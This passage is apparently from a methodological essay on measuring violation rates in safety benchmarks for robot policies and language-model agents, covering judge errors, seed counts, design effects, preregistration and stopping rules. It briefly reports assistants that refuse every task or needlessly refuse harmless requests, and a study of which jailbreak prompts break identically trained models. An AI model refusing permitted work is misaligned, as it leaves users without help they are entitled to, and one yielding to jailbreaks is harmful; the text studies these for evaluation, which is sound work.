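The measure suits constraints where harm builds up over time, such as overheating or speeding. It is a poor choice for collisions, because a fatal collision that lasts one step of a 1,000-step episode scores only 0.001.

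### Episodes that end early

An episode that ends early leaves less time for violations. Suppose one running robot exceeds the speed limit for 10 steps, then falls over at step 100, which ends the episode. Another exceeds it for 50 steps but runs all 1,000. With a budget of 25 speeding steps per episode, the first robot passes and the second fails, even though the first was speeding for 10% of its episode and the second for only 5%.

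Eckel and colleagues found this pattern with a simulated one-legged hopper. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower mean cost than the SAC-LB algorithm, but its episodes were much shorter. EMCC divides by episode length, and by that measure TRPO-Lagrangian was worse, at 0.85 against 0.76 for SAC-LB. They conclude that SAC-LB explored more safely, although the difference in batch sizes could explain some or all of that gap.

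Some benchmarks end the episode at the first violation. Marchesini and colleagues built two versions of their navigation tasks, one in which a collision ends the episode and one in which the robot passes through the obstacle and continues. The first version allows at most one collision per episode, so the same policy can have a much lower mean cost there. The share of episodes with at least one collision is the same in both, because the versions are identical until the first collision.

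Dividing by the number of steps corrects for shorter exposure only if the risk per step stays fairly constant during an episode. A robot that always falls at step 100 never reaches a hazard at step 600. The team should report how many episodes ended early and why, and grade the fall itself if it could hurt someone. The team can also start extra episodes near the late hazards and report those separately.

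### Systems that do nothing

In most benchmarks, a robot that never leaves its starting point has no violations, and neither does an assistant that refuses every task. Trained policies can also tend toward inaction. On an easier Circle2D task, WCSAC had a mean cost of 0.33 and a return of −18.1, while SAC-LB had a return of −15.6 at a similar cost. Eckel and colleagues call the WCSAC policy safe but very conservative.

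Suppose assistant E completes 900 of 1,000 tasks and commits violations in nine of them, while assistant F completes 90 of 1,000 and commits a violation in one. E's violation rate per rollout is 0.9% and F's is 0.1%, but their rates per completed task are about the same, at 1.0% and 1.1%. Reporting four counts shows this: tasks completed with and without a violation, and tasks not completed with and without one.

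When an Unfinished-Bench scenario includes a rule, the right outcome is to stop before finishing the task and report back, so an incomplete task is not always a failure. Before the runs, the team needs to decide which outcomes of each task are both safe and useful.

### Judges that make mistakes

When a language model judges the rollouts, its errors can outnumber the violations. Suppose an agent commits a violation in ten of 10,000 rollouts (0.1%). If the judge catches eight of them and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless rollouts, it produces about 100 false alarms.

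| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No violation | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

The apparent violation rate is 1.08%, nearly 11 times the true rate, and only 7% of the flags are correct. This also makes agents hard to compare. An agent with twice as many violations would get about 116 flags instead of 108, a difference easily put down to chance. If the judge wrongly flagged the safer agent slightly more often because of its writing style, that agent could easily appear less safe.

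Human review of every flag would remove the false alarms if the reviewers are accurate. At five minutes per flag, it would take nine hours. The confirmed rate would be 0.08%, much closer to the true rate but still too low, because the reviewers would not see the two violations that the judge missed.

A random sample of 500 of the 9,892 unflagged rollouts would have only about a 10% chance of including either of those two. A faster way to estimate how many violations the judge misses is to give it rollouts with known violations, taken from weaker agents or written for the purpose. The estimate depends on how closely these resemble real violations, which may be harder to spot. Mixing some unflagged rollouts into the human review also helps, because reviewers who know that every case was flagged may be too ready to agree with the judge.

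### Replaying a violation

Doctors can rarely test directly whether a drug caused an event in a particular patient. They can stop the drug and see whether the symptoms fade (dechallenge), or give it again and see whether they return (rechallenge). The European Medicines Agency lists both among the details to include in an urgent report. But stopping the drug cannot undo a stroke, and giving it again after a life-threatening reaction would usually be indefensible.

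A simulated robot has no such limits. If the team has saved the seeds and the policy, it can often reproduce the episode exactly, change one action or move one obstacle, and see whether the violation still happens. It can also test nearby situations, as Marchesini and colleagues do by sampling states close to an unsafe one and measuring how often the policy would choose the same dangerous action there. A high share suggests a general weakness, while a low one suggests that the robot reached an unusual position.

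Language-model agents are harder to replay, since the same prompt can lead to different actions even at temperature 0. A judge or a human reviewer can still regrade the saved log as often as necessary. Replays help explain a violation, but they aren't new evidence of how often it happens, so a team that reruns one bad episode 50 times to find the cause should still count it as one episode in the violation rate.

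## Choosing which randomness to repeat, and how many times

A claim about one finished system needs many evaluation episodes, and a claim about a training method needs many training runs. The number of each depends on how much the results vary within and between runs.

### Claims about one policy

If a finished policy commits a violation with probability p in each episode, and the episodes are independent, the observed rate after m episodes has the binomial variance:

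p(1 − p) / m.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. For a true rate of 0.4% and 1,000 episodes, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points, or half the rate itself. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes. When rates are small, the error as a fraction of the rate is roughly 1/√v, where v is the expected number of violations. Reducing the error to 10% of the rate therefore takes about 100 expected violations, or 25,000 episodes at a rate of 0.4%.

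*Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) measured this kind of error for one language-model agent that controls a simulated robot. The agent made 50 attempts at each of 54 task variants, and the researchers then drew smaller samples from those results. With six attempts per variant, the middle 95% of scores ranged from 30.65 to 38.51. The first six recorded attempts gave 36.55, about two points above the score from all 50. The model, harness and inputs never changed, so all the spread was evaluation noise, and more attempts reduced it.

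### Runs and episodes in one formula

For a claim about a training method, suppose the team trains k systems and tests each in m episodes. The true violation rate differs from one training run to the next, with variance σ_b² (b for between runs). Within a run, the result of a single episode has variance σ_w², which is p(1 − p) averaged over the runs. The variance of the overall rate is

Var(mean rate) = σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(km).

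Extra episodes reduce only the second term. Extra runs reduce both.

Method A from the first section had no severe violations in eight runs, one in the ninth and 39 in the tenth, with 1,000 episodes per run. The mean count is 4, and the sample variance between runs is 151.3. If every run had the same true rate of 0.4%, the expected variance would be only 1,000 × 0.004 × 0.996 = 3.98. The observed variance is about 38 times as large, a ratio called the design effect. A's 10,000 episodes therefore carry as much information about the method as 263 independent ones. The standard error of its 0.4% rate is 0.39 points, almost as large as the rate. Treating all 10,000 episodes as independent would give a standard error of 0.06 points.

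For method B, the squared deviations add up to 30, the variance is 3.3 and the ratio is 0.84. Chance often produces a ratio slightly below 1 when runs do not really differ. B's design effect is therefore about 1, so its 10,000 episodes give about as much information as 10,000 independent episodes.

The design effect also depends on how many episodes each run has:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ (the intraclass correlation) is the share of the total variance that lies between runs. For A, ρ is only 0.037, which looks negligible until it is multiplied by 999. If the team tested each of A's runs in 10,000 episodes instead of 1,000, the design effect would rise to about 370, and the 100,000 episodes would carry as much information as 270 independent ones. Ten times the testing would have added the equivalent of seven episodes.

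A small study may be unable to detect this problem in its own data. A sample of three of A's runs usually leaves out the bad one. Two-thirds of the samples that leave it out contain no violations, so the team cannot calculate a design effect. The rest contain a single violation, which gives an estimated design effect of 1.

Tasks can also cause errors that extra runs do not reduce. Reveron-Fonseca uses a longer version of the formula, with separate terms for the training seed, the map, the way particular seeds suit particular maps, and evaluation noise. If every run is tested on the same 64 maps and those maps happen to be easy, training more agents will not correct the error. The error largely cancels in a comparison of two methods on the same maps, but it remains in any claim about how safe one method would be on new maps.

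The number of runs needed also depends on the measure. In that study, about ten seeds per method were enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success, but a yes-or-no verdict on whether each agent had learned the task would have needed about 100, because most of the variance in that verdict was evaluation noise. Repeating the evaluation would reduce this noise and add little time. Training took five or six minutes per run, while three extra evaluations of every saved network took about one minute. If noise makes up the same 76% of the variance in the comparison between methods, averaging four verdicts per run would reduce the number of seeds needed from about 100 to about 43.

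### The chance of missing a bad run

When violations come from an occasional training failure, the team also needs to know how likely its runs are to include that failure. If the failure affects a fraction q of training runs, the chance that none of k runs has it is (1 − q)^k.

| Training runs | Chance of missing a fault in 1 run in 10 | Chance of missing a fault in 1 run in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 86% |
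| 5 | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% |
| 29 | 5% | 23% |
| 59 | 0.2% | 5% |

It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one run in 10, and 59 runs for one in 20. For a rarer fault that affects a fraction q of runs, it takes about 3/q runs.

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) give a real example close to the last column. They trained DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on PuddleWorld, where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding puddles. About 5% of the runs did very badly. A sample of ten had about a 60% chance of containing none of these runs, and in one such sample four of their intervals missed the true mean. They needed about 20 runs to show how much the results varied and 30 to estimate the mean accurately. They saw rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment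 they tried, including one with a cliff, where a few agents learned to jump off straight away.

By the same arithmetic, we can say with 95% confidence that the worst of 29 runs is at least as bad as 90% of all the runs the method could produce. This is a one-sided version of a tolerance interval, which Patterson and colleagues suggest for describing how much individual agents vary. A confidence interval for the mean keeps shrinking as runs are added, whereas a tolerance interval approaches the range that most runs fall in. That range matters more than the mean for a fleet that runs on one trained controller.

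All of this assumes that the team recognises a faulty run when it has one. A's bad run had severe violations in 3.9% of episodes, so 76 episodes would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. With 30 episodes, there would have been a 30% chance of seeing none. If the bad run had a violation rate of 0.5%, the team would need 598 episodes per run. (A later section covers what a count of zero can rule out.)

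### Splitting a budget between runs and episodes

Suppose that one training run costs T and one evaluation episode costs e, both in hours of computing. The total cost is then k(T + me). Multiplying this by the variance of the mean rate removes k:

(σ_b² + σ_w²/m) × (T + me).

More episodes per run make the first bracket smaller and the second one larger. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the best number of episodes per run:

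m = √[(T/e) × (σ_w²/σ_b²)].

This formula does not depend on the budget, so a team with twice the money should train about twice as many systems and test each one for as long as before.

For A, σ_w² is 0.00385 and σ_b² is 0.000147, a ratio of about 26. If training takes ten hours and the computer can then run 1,000 episodes per hour, a training run takes as long as 10,000 episodes, and the best m is √(10,000 × 26), or about 510. In 110 hours, the team could fit ten and a half runs of that length. Half a run is useless, so the team trains ten systems and spends the remaining ten hours testing them, with 1,000 episodes each. The table compares this with designs that use fewer runs and more episodes.

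| Runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error for A | Standard error for B | Chance of missing a fault in 1 run in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26,667 | 80,000 | 0.70 points | 0.02 points | 73% |
| 5 | 12,000 | 60,000 | 0.54 points | 0.03 points | 59% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.39 points | 0.06 points | 35% |

If the method turns out to be like B, three runs give the more precise result, because the runs hardly differ and the three-run design has eight times as many episodes. The team does not know in advance which kind of method it has. Training ten systems when three would have been enough raises B's standard error from 0.02 to 0.06 points, which will seldom change a decision. But if the method is like A, a team that trains only three will usually miss the bad run and report a violation rate near zero. Unless there is good evidence that runs behave alike, it is better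 to spend the money on more runs.

Slow episodes favor fewer rollouts per run. If fine-tuning a small language model takes as long as ten rollouts, and the runs vary as much as A's, the formula gives only 16 rollouts per run. Many of the faulty models would then show no violations, but the team could train and test far more models in the same total time.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

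Interest in this problem grew after *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* reported an experiment with ten identically configured runs. Comparing two groups of five gave a p-value of 0.0016, meaning that chance would supposedly produce such a large difference less than twice in 1,000 comparisons. At the time, papers commonly averaged fewer than five runs, and some reported only the best ones.

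That p-value probably exaggerates how unusual the result was. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so even the most lopsided split would come up by chance 0.8% of the time, which is five times the p-value. The experiment shows that misleading splits exist but is weak evidence of how often they occur.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured this more directly. They repeatedly drew two groups at random from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference. Any difference a test found was a false alarm, which should happen 5% of the time at the usual 5% level. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results, gave false alarms about 10% of the time. Welch's t-test, the standard test for groups with unequal variances, did better but was still slightly above 5%. In an earlier example,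 both tests had found a significant difference between two groups of five seeds from the same algorithm.

Small samples also lower a test's power, which is its probability of detecting a true difference of a given size. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control, on a simulated running robot. The variants' mean returns differed by 1,382, nearly 40% of the weaker one's return. They calculated that a test with five seeds per variant would have a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size, and that ten seeds per variant would reduce this to 19%.

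A power calculation requires an estimate of how much runs vary, which usually comes from a small pilot study. Colas and colleagues give an example in which a five-run pilot underestimates the standard deviation by 40%, which is fairly ordinary bad luck, and the team plans seven runs when it needs 17. They therefore recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and then more runs than the calculation indicates.

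Rare violations make small pilots even less reliable. A pilot that used five of A's ten runs would miss the bad run half the time. The five runs would then show almost no variation, so the calculation would give a very small number of runs for the main study. Even a pilot of 20 runs has a 12% chance of missing a fault that affects one run in ten.

In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues tested eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. They chose ten seeds for their main results because the confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. Part of the early narrowing would occur even if the spread of the scores stayed the same, because a standard t interval halves in width between three and five seeds. CRAX's average interval width fell by nearly that much.

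Averaging also obscures large differences between tasks. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% of the mean on two navigation tasks but about 30% on three harder ones. Even with 20 seeds, it stayed at around 30% on the hardest tasks because an agent occasionally failed to learn a useful policy. Ten seeds may be reasonable for comparing mean scores, but adding seeds beyond five still helps considerably in finding a fault that affects one run in ten. The chance of missing the fault falls from 59% with five seeds to 35% with ten and 12% with 20.

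### A check with six seeds

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) presents O3SRL, a method that learns from recorded data instead of trial and error. The main results use three seeds, with 20 evaluation episodes per policy and a strict cost budget of 5. The researchers later increased the number of seeds to six and concluded that the results were stable, a check that more papers should include. The table shows some of their costs as a multiple of the budget, so a value of up to 1 is within budget.

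| Task | Mean cost, 3 seeds (± standard deviation) | Mean cost, 6 seeds (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 0.06 ± 0.07 | 0.26 ± 0.25 |
| DroneCircle | 0.23 ± 0.34 | 0.02 ± 0.04 |
| CarCircle | 0.11 ± 0.16 | 0.04 ± 0.10 |
| DroneRun | 0.68 ± 1.18 | 0.74 ± 0.67 |

On BallCircle, the mean cost rose from 0.06 with three seeds to 0.26 with six. If the six seeds included the original three results unchanged, the three new policies must have averaged about 0.46, nearly eight times the mean of the first three.

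However, the DroneCircle figures show that the original results cannot all have stayed the same. Costs are never negative, so adding three policies to a group that averages 0.23 cannot bring the mean below about 0.11, yet the table gives 0.02. CarCircle has the same problem. The team may have trained or evaluated the first three policies again, or the table may contain an error. Either way, the new seeds alone may not explain the rise on BallCircle. Fresh evaluations could explain part of it, since each policy had only 20 episodes.

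Chemingui and colleagues are right that the verdicts are stable, because every mean stayed below 1. But a more serious problem is that one of the three DroneRun policies used about twice its budget, on a task that the paper lists as safe. Three costs that average 0.68 can have a standard deviation of 1.18 only if two are practically zero and the third is about 2.04. With six seeds, the standard deviation of 0.67 is also too large for every policy to have been within budget.

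Computing time is a poor reason for stopping at three or six seeds here. Training took about 20 minutes per seed on one GPU, so 29 seeds on DroneRun would take less than ten hours.

Seeds do not always matter this much. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) measured four algorithms that learn to reach goals from recorded data, and found mean variances between seeds of 0.0025 to 0.0043 in four environments, or standard deviations of roughly 5 to 7 percentage points in the success rate. The paper reasonably concludes that seed noise does not explain the much larger differences it studied. But whether variation between seeds is small depends on the rate being measured, and a spread of 5 points would be more than 12 times a violation rate of 0.4%.

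### Sources of randomness in language models

A language-model agent has more sources of randomness than a small policy. Its developers pretrain a base model on a huge body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both stages involve chance, and the agent's behavior also varies between rollouts.

| Source | What varies | How to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Initial weights, order of the text | Pretrain another base model |
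| Post-training | Order of the training examples | Post-train the same base model again |
| Decoding | The words the model picks | Run the same task again |
| Tasks | Which scenarios the benchmark contains | Write or draw new scenarios |
| Environment | Tool errors, delays, other users' actions | Run again in a fresh environment |

Rerunning a task usually varies the randomness in decoding and the environment together, which is fine if the claim covers both. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a coding agent's runs often diverge within the first few per cent of their text, and that these small early differences lead to different solutions. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on the first attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on about 37% of tasks. If violations vary as much, one rollout per scenario can give a fair estimate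 of the overall rate but can't reliably identify which scenarios are dangerous.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured variation from decoding separately from variation from training. They fine-tuned two small open models on ordinary instruction data and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. Testing the same model five times gave somewhat different scores, and the spread was generally larger for fine-tuned models than for the originals. They then repeated the fine-tuning with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

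This was the widest gap among 40 combinations of model, dataset, training length and decoding temperature. Fine-tuning raised the score substantially with every seed, so one run would have been enough to detect the increase. But the ranges for low and high temperature often overlapped, so a researcher with only one fine-tuned model could have drawn the wrong conclusion about temperature's effect.

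*Safety for Whom?* (2026) found smaller differences between two seeds when post-training an 8-billion-parameter model. Across three training recipes, the rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests differed between seeds by at most 2.3 percentage points. The rate of needless refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous differed by up to 8 points. The study avoids expressing these differences as a percentage of the mean, because tiny differences look huge when the mean is near zero. This suits its purpose, but when a severe violation happens in 0.4% of rollouts, a 2.3-point difference could separate an acceptable model from a dangerous one. Two seeds also have an 81% chance of missing a fault that affects one run in ten.

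### A study of 150 models

The studies above vary only what happens after pretraining. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) also varied pretraining in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They trained 75 base models of a billion parameters each, using three seeds for each of 25 pretraining data recipes. They then ran the same safety training on every base model with two different seeds, which gave 150 models.

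The researchers collected 20 responses from each model to about 3,200 prompts designed to get past its safeguards, and recorded how often it failed to refuse each one. They then measured how closely pairs of models agreed on which prompts caused failures, using a correlation corrected for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt. A correlation of 1 means complete agreement.

| What differs between the two models | Mean correlation |
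|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and data recipe | 0.779 |

Two models that share a base model fail on nearly the same prompts. Two models pretrained separately on the same data agree noticeably less, and changing the data as well makes little further difference. This order held for every recipe. Smaller models, with 150 and 300 million parameters, showed a similar drop in agreement when the pretraining run changed but the data did not.

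The overall failure rate followed a different pattern. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models (95% interval 12–70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16–59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11–37%). These shares are imprecise, but if they are right, a developer who keeps the recipe fixed and repeats only the post-training will see 37% (19/51) of the variance between complete training runs. A standard error based on those repeats would be about 40% too small for a claim about the whole training process.

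Chang and colleagues also pretrained one model twice more with its original seed. The three models agreed with one another barely more than models with different seeds did. Their initial weights and data order were identical, but parallel computations on graphics processors can round numbers slightly differently, and these differences can grow over a long training run. In Reveron-Fonseca's small agents, by contrast, the same seed reproduced the weights exactly. For large models, the unit to count is the completed training run, because the same seed can produce models with different weaknesses.

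These models are small by current standards and their failures were common, so the study does not establish how often a frontier model would acquire a rare, severe fault in pretraining. But it shows that two models with the same data and safety training can have different weaknesses, and that repeating only the last stage of training would miss most of that difference.

### When nobody can afford to retrain

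Repeating training 29 times is practical for most reinforcement learning benchmarks, even though no company will pretrain a frontier model that many times to measure a violation rate. One algorithm in CRAX trains in 13 minutes on a single processor, and Reveron-Fonseca trained 188 agents on a laptop. A team that can train 29 small policies overnight should not justify training fewer by pointing to models that take months to train.

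Evaluators can still make a strong claim about an existing frontier model without a second training run, such as "This model, with this harness and these settings, committed a severe violation in 12 of 10,000 rollouts." The claim requires enough rollouts and a range of tasks that resembles the intended use. It is often the claim that matters most, since customers will use that particular model, not an average of the models the company might have trained.

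The evaluators can also compare two released models. If one commits far fewer violations on the same tasks, a customer has good reason to choose it. But the result does not show that its developer has a better method of safety training, because with only one training run per method, the difference could be due to luck. *What Broke & Why* likewise rejects a single seed as evidence of a two-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning, because differences between seeds can easily be larger than that.

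A developer who repeats the post-training can make a somewhat broader claim, such as "starting from this base model, our safety training gave violation rates between 0.1% and 0.3% in ten runs." The claim should name the base model, because another one might respond differently to the same training.

Experiments with small models can provide evidence about complete training runs. Chang and colleagues avoided most of the expense by using base models that other researchers had already released with several seeds. If the violation rate varies widely between runs at several sizes, the developer has reason to expect variation in frontier models too. Low variation in small models is weaker evidence of consistency at the frontier, because a large model can commit violations that a small one cannot.

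Results from one released model don't show that the same process will produce a safe model next time, so the developer needs to test each new version before release, even if the method has not changed. This testing requires only rollouts.

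## Fixing seeds, analysis and stopping rule in advance

A team can train many systems and still publish a misleading violation rate if it decides which runs to count after seeing the results. Drug trials had the same problem for decades. Their main remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses, outcome measures and analysis plan before collecting data.

### What trial registration was meant to stop

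Drug companies and researchers could hide an unwelcome result in two ways. One was to leave the whole trial unpublished. If 20 teams test a useless drug and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one trial will seem to show a benefit, and doctors may never hear about the others. The other was outcome switching, where a trial measures several outcomes and the paper presents the one with the best result as the main outcome. With ten unrelated outcomes, a useless drug has a 40% chance of seeming to improve at least one. Evidence of side effects could be hidden in the same ways, and *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for AI evaluations by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, notes that medical researchers often buried it or played it down.

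A public register exposes both practices. It shows that a trial exists even if nobody publishes the results, and it records the main outcome with a date, so anyone can check it against the paper. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. Standard care and other things also changed over those years, so trial registration may not explain the whole drop. But such a steep drop suggests that many of the earlier successes depended on researchers being able to choose an outcome late.

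### Preregistration in machine learning

Machine learning took up the idea much later. In December 2020, the NeurIPS conference hosted a workshop on preregistration as an alternative way to publish. The workshop proposal, *The pre-registration experiment*, argued that the field rewards researchers for beating the best previous score, so they leave out negative results and other groups waste time repeating them. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contain 23 papers, two of which mention reinforcement learning in their titles. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, made the same case at a second event a year later.

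van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, drafted preregistration questions for studies of language processing. They also argued for registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan before the experiments begin. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) took up the question of whether to make preregistration compulsory. Neither practice became standard, and a column in the online magazine of AAAI, a large AI society, found hardly any trace of registered reports in the field.

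Interest in preregistration has grown again as AI evaluations have started to inform safety decisions. Carro and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute already uses it, and Chang and colleagues registered their predictions for the study of 150 models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. They require a public plan, a single main outcome, and a count of every excluded participant with the reason. The guidelines don't cover benchmarks without human participants, but most of these requirements are easy to apply there because they concern decisions any experimenter has to make. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

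### Choosing the outcome or the seeds late

Outcome switching is just as easy in a safety benchmark. Methods A and B from the first section both have an overall violation rate of 0.4%. If the main outcome is the share of training runs with any severe violation, A looks safer, because only two of its ten runs had one, while all ten of B's did. B looks safer if the main outcome is the share of runs with severe violations in more than 1% of episodes, because one of A's runs exceeded that threshold and none of B's did. Both outcomes are reasonable, so a team that chooses between them after seeing the results can declare either method safer.

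Choosing seeds after seeing their results has a similar effect. *Let's Play Again* treats this as a multiple comparisons procedure, one that generates several candidates, gives each a noisy score and selects the best. The winner's score is biased because the winner has usually been lucky as well as good. The bias grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with longer tests.

For violations, the bias from selecting the best policy can be large. If ten policies all have a true violation rate of 0.4% and each is tested in 1,000 episodes, the average count is four, but the lowest of the ten counts averages about 1.3. A team that picks the policy with the lowest count and reports that count will, on average, understate its violation rate by about two-thirds. One remedy in *Let's Play Again* is to sample the winner's scores again, which here means running the chosen policy in 1,000 new episodes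 and reporting only those. This corrects a claim about that policy, but a claim about the training method still needs all ten runs.

Patterson and colleagues showed how seed selection can affect a published comparison when they tried to reproduce the learning curves of SAC, a popular algorithm, on a simulated running robot. The original paper used five runs. With 30 runs and a random exploration phase that the paper had not mentioned, they matched its average but found a wider spread. Keeping only the best five of the 30 seeds gave the closest match. This doesn't prove that the original team selected its seeds, because the plots show the range from the worst run to the best, which is naturally narrower with five runs than with 30. But readers cannot rule out selection without a seed list published in advance.

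### Keeping the best three

In *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021) trained a simulated boat to reach targets without hitting obstacles, using ten seeds per algorithm. Their success curves cover all ten seeds, but their safety table covers only the three with the highest success rates, a selection they disclosed. For each of those seeds, they averaged results over the most successful saved models (five according to the caption, ten according to the text).

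For a given danger, such as an obstacle close on the left, the table gives the share of possible sensor readings for which the network would choose a forbidden action, such as turning left. It doesn't count collisions. On the left-turn rule, one algorithm's three seeds scored 9.3%, 5.3% and 0%. Selecting runs by success suits one of the paper's main points, that policies with similar success rates can differ greatly in safety. It is much less suitable for a safety baseline, because a crash ends the episode as a failure and ranking by success therefore tends to discard the runs that crashed most.

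It also weakens the paper's claim that its proposed safety check is fast enough. The check compares each sensor reading with a list of known unsafe ones before the boat acts, and the paper finds that this always takes less than 0.09 seconds, just under the 0.1 seconds between decisions. A policy from one of the other seven seeds might have a longer list, and checking it could take more than 0.1 seconds.

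The effect of such a rule is easy to calculate. If a fault affects one training run in ten and the faulty runs always rank last, a team that trains five systems and keeps the best three will get these results:

| Faulty runs among the five | Chance | Faulty runs in a table of all five | Faulty runs in a table of the best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 32.8% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 2 | 0 |
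| 3 or more | 0.9% | 3 or more | 1 or more |

Selection hides the fault in 40% of all studies, which is 98% of the studies whose runs included it. If studies reported only the best three of ten runs, a faulty run would appear in fewer than one in a million studies.

### Checkpoints and reruns

Training usually saves several versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and the last is not always the best. A team can choose among them, but it can't also use the episodes it chose with to calculate the reported violation rate. If 20 checkpoints each have a true violation rate of 2% and the team tests each in 100 episodes, there is a 94% chance that at least one will have no violations.

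Researchers in other parts of machine learning avoid this with a test set, which they use only once, after choosing the model. But they can still be tempted to use it again. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) asked six PhD students to preregister and carry out a prediction task. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three of the students described steps that reused the test data.

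Their template has one phase before training and another before testing, and researchers register the random seeds in the second. Registering seeds then is safe for a claim about one finished model, because the model has not yet been tested on unseen data. But it is too late for a claim about a training method, because the team could have trained 20 models and registered only the best. A benchmark plan should fix the seeds before training and can confirm the chosen checkpoints before the final evaluation.

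Rerunning after a bad result hides faults too. Three runs have a 73% chance of missing a fault that affects one run in ten. If a team blames any faulty run on a bug and trains three new systems, the chance of ending with a fault-free set rises to 93%. Fixing a real bug is fine, but the team then needs to rerun every seed for every method and report the first set as well.

### Accounting for every run that started

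Some patients in a drug trial stop taking the drug, often because of side effects. Leaving them out would make the drug look safer than it is. Trials therefore use intention-to-treat analysis, which compares all patients by assigned group, whether or not they finished the treatment. The 2026 guidelines make this the main analysis for AI trials and allow a second one that accounts for who used the AI.

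A benchmark report should account for every training run that started, including runs that crash, time out or diverge (the network's weights grow out of control). Patterson and colleagues warn against deleting a diverged run or replacing it with a new seed, because divergence may be a sign of how the algorithm behaves. They note that scientists who study rats in mazes often exclude animals that perform badly, but those scientists know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no such justification for excluding runs.

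How to treat a run that doesn't finish depends on the cause. If a power cut stops a run, the team can restart it with the same seed. If the weights diverge, the method has failed with that seed. Suppose a team starts 30 runs, three diverge, and one of the other 27 has severe violations. The faulty share is 3.7% of the finished runs, or 13.3% of all runs if the three failures count as faulty. The first figure describes the controllers that somebody could deploy, and the second is the cautious figure for the method. Readers need both figures and the reason for each failure.

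Rollouts by language-model agents need the same care. If an assistant releases an unapproved payment and then the connection drops, a harness that automatically retries may overwrite the log of the violation. The team should keep every attempt and grade whatever happened before the failure.

### Stopping when the count looks good

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the sample size does not depend on the results. For example, a team might want to show with 95% confidence that a policy commits a severe violation in fewer than 1% of episodes. If it fixes the sample size in advance, it can claim this after 299 episodes with no violations, 473 with at most one, 628 with at most two, 773 with at most three or 913 with at most four. If the true rate is exactly 1%, each of these tests has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the policy, but a team that checks at all five points and stops at the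 first pass has a 12% chance of doing so. With no limit on the number of checks, that chance would slowly approach 100%.

Stopping at a bad result distorts the estimate in the other direction. If the team stops at the first violation and divides one by the number of episodes so far, its estimates for the same policy will average 4.7%.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs and episodes in advance and calculate the result once, at the end. Alternatively, the team can use a method that stays valid however often it checks the results. In one such method, the team keeps a running score that starts at 1. To test whether the violation rate is below 1%, it first picks a lower rate that it hopes is closer to the true rate, such as 0.1%. After each episode, it multiplies the score by the probability of that result at 0.1%, divided by its probability at 1%. The score is therefore multiplied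 by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, after an episode with no violation, and by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, after an episode with one.

If the true rate is 1%, the expected multiplier is

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. The team can therefore look after every episode and claim a rate below 1% as soon as the score reaches 20. This takes 332 episodes with no violations, only 33 more than the fixed sample. With one violation along the way, it takes 587 instead of 473.

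Repeating the calculation for every possible rate gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate. At any moment, the upper bound is the highest rate whose score has never reached 20. The team has to choose the 0.1% before seeing data, but a poor choice only makes the test longer.

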